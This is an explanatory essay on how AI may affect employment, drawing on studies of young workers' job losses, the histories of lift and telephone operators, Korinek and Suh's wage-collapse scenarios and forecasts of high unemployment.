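The studies also measure exposure differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ratings of tasks that language models can speed up, by which bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are exposed. The Richmond economists use the overlap between an occupation's tasks and the text of AI patents, and their examples of exposed work include engineers. So a clerk who can't find work may count towards AI's effect in one study but not in another. In California, changing the measure changes the number of highly exposed claims by almost a third. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures and found young people's employment falling in the most exposed fifth with each of them, so the choice of measure affects the size of the result more than its direction.

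The starting date matters as much. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and 2021, so a study that starts then will find a larger fall than one that starts in 2019. Researchers who start in late 2022 treat the release of ChatGPT as the turning point, though few firms were using it in the months that followed.

Most of the studies that find an effect find that it is concentrated among young people, comes through hiring more than through layoffs, and is too small to have moved the national unemployment rate much. The studies that find no effect mostly measured overall employment, total claims or unemployment, where an effect of that kind would be hard to see.

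This pattern could have a cause other than AI. Since 2022, American firms have both hired and dismissed fewer people at every age, which economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. This mainly affects people who need a first job. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people entering them start at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. A general hiring slowdown could therefore open a gap between exposed and other jobs among 22-to-25-year-olds even if no firm used AI.

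Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence against the hiring freeze explanation. They found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and, in a smaller sample, among workers aged 18 to 21. In both groups, exposed and less exposed jobs depend on new hires to a more similar degree. The decline was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, though some of those states may also have the most technology firms. The gap kept widening as interest rates stabilised and then fell. If firms start hiring freely again and young people in exposed occupations catch up, the freeze will have been the better explanation. If everyone else catches up and they don't, it will be hard to attribute the gap to anything but AI.

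## When occupations disappear, and the case for expecting high unemployment

Low unemployment in late 2026 does not show whether costs, laws and bundled tasks will keep most people in work for good or only postpone job losses. The histories of lift operators and telephone operators give some support to each view.

### Lift operators

The automatic lift dates from 1900, but Americans took five decades to feel comfortable in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Most new lifts in 1950 still weren't automatic. By 1959 nearly all new lifts were, according to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*. Operators in older buildings could stay until the owner replaced the lift, so operators' jobs probably disappeared more slowly than orders for manned lifts did.

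Lift operators' jobs were disappearing within a decade or so of 1950, although people had kept doing the work for half a century after machines became able to do it. An economist in 1950 might have taken that long survival as evidence that the occupation was safe. Flight engineers were similarly displaced once two-pilot jets had proved safe.

Few occupations have disappeared because of automation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he attributed only the loss of lift operators largely to automation. Fox News counts 32 others that vanished because demand fell and five that became technologically obsolete. Bessen's examples are boarding-house keepers for the first group and telegraph operators for the second. He also checked the 37 occupations that Frey and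 Osborne's group had labelled automatable in 2013, and found that machines had not completely taken over any of them by 2016.

Counting only the occupations that disappeared understates automation's effect on jobs, because an occupation is left out as long as some people still do the work. American cloth mills lost about 95 percent of their production workers between 1958 and 2011, but this would not count as a disappearance. Telegraph operators also lost their work to technology, even though no machine took over their exact tasks.

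### Telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened to workers when machines took over a large occupation. In 1920, about 2 percent of working American women were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Most worked for AT&T, the country's largest employer. AT&T then brought in dial telephones and mechanical switches. After two or three years of preparation, it usually converted all of a smaller city within a few minutes.

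Similar cities switched at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare cities that had switched with cities that hadn't. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. The study covered more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940, and used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who had changed their names when they married.

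The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent immediately after a city switched. Women who already had the job suffered most. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than they would have been without the switch. Among those still in work, typical pay in their occupations had fallen by 5 percent, while it had risen by 8 percent for operators in other cities. Of 78 displaced operators traced by a government survey after a year, the telephone company had rehired 18 and 33 had found work in other industries, but many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

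The young women who came after them did much better, even though machines often replace entry-level jobs and newcomers seldom have a union or an employer who can transfer them, as the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* explains. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women in later years were as likely to be working as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants for less. The youngest were the most likely to end up in restaurants.

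The estimated change in the overall employment rate was 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs came to only 0.66 points, so the estimate is too imprecise to establish on its own that other employers made up for the loss. The growth in particular occupations is better evidence. The share of working young women in secretarial jobs rose about three times as much as it would have if the missing operators had spread evenly across other work, and the share in restaurants rose about thirteen times as much.

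Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a switch. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any before. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for workers who had become available. Manufacturing cities and cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand were less able to absorb displaced workers in this way.

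### AI can do many kinds of mental work at once

People who would have become telephone operators could become typists instead, because dial telephones could not do typists' work. People who expect high unemployment argue that AI will leave displaced workers without such alternatives. The Ringer's *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse* (2026) describes a widespread feeling among journalists and AI developers that AI, unlike any earlier technology, could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and keep unemployment high, though its host finds such predictions implausible. The argument has three premises: AI can do most mental tasks, it improves quickly, and it may also do the new tasks that displaced workers used to move into.

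A language model can type, translate, post invoices, draft contracts and write code. A clerk who loses her job to one firm's software will find much the same software at the next firm. Moving up to better-paid work may not help her either. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, found that technical progress in the 20th century consistently raised demand for better-paid occupations that require more education. Researchers now rate those occupations as the most exposed to AI.

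The usual reply is that AI's abilities are uneven, so people can do the work it does badly. Noahpinion expects firms to hire generalists for that work. It cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard in Denmark, where most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. In late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours of more than 2 percent. But AI could do far less then than it can now, and Noahpinion accepts that AI may replace all human jobs in the longer run.

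Physical and face-to-face work is a stronger reply, since a language model can't do it and it employs millions of people. Many people who would otherwise have become telephone operators went into this kind of work. These jobs could absorb a lot of office workers, but at lower pay, and pay would fall further as more people applied. For office work this premise is largely true, which is a good reason not to treat the telephone operators' history as a forecast.

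### AI improves quickly

AT&T took until 1978 to convert its whole network to dial telephones, almost sixty years after it began installing them. AI is moving faster. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) reports that the computing power used in leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months, while the performance of computer chips doubled every two years.

In the earlier calculation, displacing a tenth of jobs within one year raised unemployment far more than displacing them over ten years. Obstacles that only delay automation can therefore prevent most of the unemployment, even if they save no jobs in the end, because people retire and young people choose other work. This is the best answer to the objection that obstacles merely postpone the problem, but it holds only if the losses come gradually. Lift operators' jobs were safe for fifty years and then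 disappeared rapidly, and chains of automated tasks could cause similarly sudden losses.

Sceptics also point out that predictions about how fast AI will advance have often been wrong. According to Chicago Booth Review, Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. His mistake is a reason to doubt predicted dates, but we can learn little from it about AI systems that can already do much of that work.

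A better reply is that computing power is limited. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that the economy's computers can perform at most about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, all the computers together match 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so even if AI could do every job tomorrow, firms could not run enough of it to replace everyone.

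However, a computer doesn't have to imitate a brain to do someone's work. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation but takes a brain the equivalent of billions. The capacity figure also relies on a source from 2023, and firms have built many data centres since. Scarce computing power may slow the automation of difficult work for some years, but it gives little protection to a clerk who matches payments to invoices.

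### AI may do the new tasks too

Over the last two centuries, new kinds of work kept appearing as machines took over old ones. Korinek and Suh argue that these new jobs only recombine basic mental functions that people already had. Writing prompts for AI systems was a new job, for example, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that can perform each of those functions could do the new job as soon as the job appears.

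Even with earlier technology, new work did not always appear where people had lost it. *New Frontiers* found that new tasks emerge in response to rising demand and to inventions that make workers more useful, but not in response to falling demand or inventions that replace workers. This seems to conflict with the telephone study. The findings may differ because secretarial work was an existing occupation that spread into more industries, not a new kind of work.

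Optimists reply that people have always been bad at imagining future jobs. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations. Economists' inability to name the new jobs of 2040 therefore doesn't show that there won't be any, but nobody can count on them either.

A stronger reply is that customers and voters may want a person to do some jobs, however well a machine does them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic jobs" and cite priests and judges. In Friis and Riley's survey, Americans found automation morally repugnant in 12 percent of occupations. These jobs would survive even perfect machines. Whether they could employ most of the workforce depends on what share of income people would spend on them, which nobody knows.

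The premise that AI can do new tasks as well as old ones is the least certain of the three and the most important. If it is true, the fact that earlier economies recovered from automation no longer shows that this one will.

### Wages as machines approach all tasks

Korinek and Suh modeled what happens as machines become able to do nearly everything. Production requires many tasks, which differ in how much computing they take. Machines can do the tasks that take less than a certain amount, and that amount rises over time. People can do all the tasks. The tasks are complements, so a large amount of one does not make up for a lack of another.

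Let m be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers. Korinek and Suh often set the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one task can stand in for another, at 0.5. Measured in units of what one worker would produce without machines, output is then

output = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

The wage equals the output that one extra worker adds. With one worker and ten machines, it is output² × (1 − m)², which gives the following results.

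| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91 percent |
| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65 percent |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38 percent |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11 percent |
| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

At first, automation raises wages, because machines get plenty of the easy tasks done and only people can do the rest. Once machines can do more than about 70 percent of tasks, so many workers crowd into the remaining ones that each additional worker adds less. Wages fall by three quarters between 70 and 90 percent, even though a tenth of tasks still need a person at 90 percent. Beyond 91 percent, there are too few human tasks to keep everyone busy, so some people do the same tasks as machines and earn what it would cost to use a machine instead.

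Rising wages therefore don't guarantee safety, even for a whole economy. But the table holds the number of machines fixed, and firms would build more. With a hundred machines per worker instead of ten, the wage at 90 percent automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation, which eventually lowers wages, and investment, which raises them.

They simulated four versions of the race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do.

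| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | They keep rising, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
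| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, while others stay hard | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains that the scenarios differ mainly in how task difficulty is distributed. If some tasks will always be too hard for machines, wages can rise forever, provided that automation isn't too fast. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, automation is too fast if the share of tasks that only people can do falls by more than 18 percent a year, because the stock of machines can't grow faster than that in the long run. They chose these values for illustration, so the 18 percent limit is not an empirical estimate.

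Other assumptions make the outlook worse. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of a resource such as land or minerals to their model, that limit eventually constrained investment. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peaked after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earned no more than a machine.

None of these scenarios includes unemployment, because the model assumes that everyone finds work at the going wage. In a real economy, a collapse in wages would put people out of work if minimum wages stopped employers from paying less, or if people preferred to live on benefits or savings. Otherwise people would keep working for low pay, and the unemployment rate might hardly change.

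Restrepo, who has sat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic since May 2025, also expects people to keep working after AI can do every job. In his model, a worker's labor is worth as much as the computing power it saves. If replacing an hour of a clerk's work takes computing power that could have produced $15 of something else, no employer will pay her more than $15 an hour. People also keep some jobs in the model because those jobs pay too little to be worth automating.

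Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh expect them to peak and then collapse. They agree that workers' share of total income would fall towards zero as computing power grew. Most people would then depend on income from owning part of the machines or from a government that taxed the owners.

### Who forecasts high unemployment

In May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Elon Musk has said that in a good AI future, "probably none of us will have a job". Both men run companies that develop AI and may be inclined to overrate its power, although Amodei has little commercial reason to frighten the public.

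Unemployment of 10 percent would mean about 10 million more Americans out of work than in November 2026, and 20 percent would mean about 27 million more. If people kept finding work at the usual rate of 28 percent a month, the monthly separation rate would have to rise from 1.2 to 3.1 percent for unemployment to reach 10 percent. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, the separation rate would have to rise to 7 percent, with about 9 million people losing or leaving their jobs each month. But slower hiring alone could produce 10 percent unemployment, as calculated earlier, so the lower end of Amodei's range is conceivable without a very large wave of layoffs. The upper end would require a change unlike anything in the current employment data.

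Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, took the opposite view in August 2026. According to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post interview, he sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction" and expects demand for experienced workers such as senior programmers to stay high, though he still thinks AI will affect entry-level jobs. His view deserves attention because his own study is among the best evidence that AI is already hurting some workers. But his view relies heavily on what AI has done so far, and the argument that AI is different is about what it will be able to do next.

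People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may still expect large changes. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's transformation of the economy.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

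These dates are compatible with Amodei's forecast because they are for the last office occupation to be automated. Unemployment could reach 10 percent long before then if AI took over customer service, bookkeeping and programming within a few years. It could also stay low after 2050 if firms were slow to adopt the technology or people moved into physical work. The panel's dates are more relevant to Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, which requires machines that can do most, though not quite all, tasks.

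### When the share of jobs at risk is too low

As the office with ten clerks showed, job losses can exceed the share of jobs at risk. Suppose r is that share, a is the fraction of those jobs that disappear, and d is the fall in staff needed in all other jobs, after allowing for extra sales. Then

share of jobs lost = a × r + d × (1 − r)

| Jobs at risk (r) | At-risk jobs that disappear (a) | Fall in staff elsewhere (d) | Jobs lost |
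|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent | None | 10 percent | 9.1 percent |
| 9 percent | Half | 10 percent | 13.6 percent |
| 47 percent | Half | 10 percent | 28.8 percent |
| 47 percent | Half | 45 percent | 47.4 percent |

Job losses could easily exceed the low estimate of 9 percent. If AI saves enough time for employers to manage with a tenth fewer people in jobs it can't fully do, losses pass 9 percent even if every at-risk job survives. Exceeding the high estimate of 47 percent would take much larger cuts. Low estimates are therefore the most likely to understate job losses, particularly where lower prices bring in few extra customers.

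Old estimates can also be too low because machines have since overcome some of the bottlenecks that Frey and Osborne listed in 2013. Employers can reorganise work so that a machine can do it without the skill that protected the job. Customers can switch to a product that doesn't need the worker, as bank customers did with apps. A score based on a teller's tasks would not have included that loss.

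Whether such losses would turn into lasting unemployment depends mainly on whether there is new work for people to do. If employers find other work for displaced workers, as they did for the would-be telephone operators, a country can lose more jobs than are counted as at risk and still have low unemployment. If AI does the new work too, far smaller losses could raise unemployment for years.
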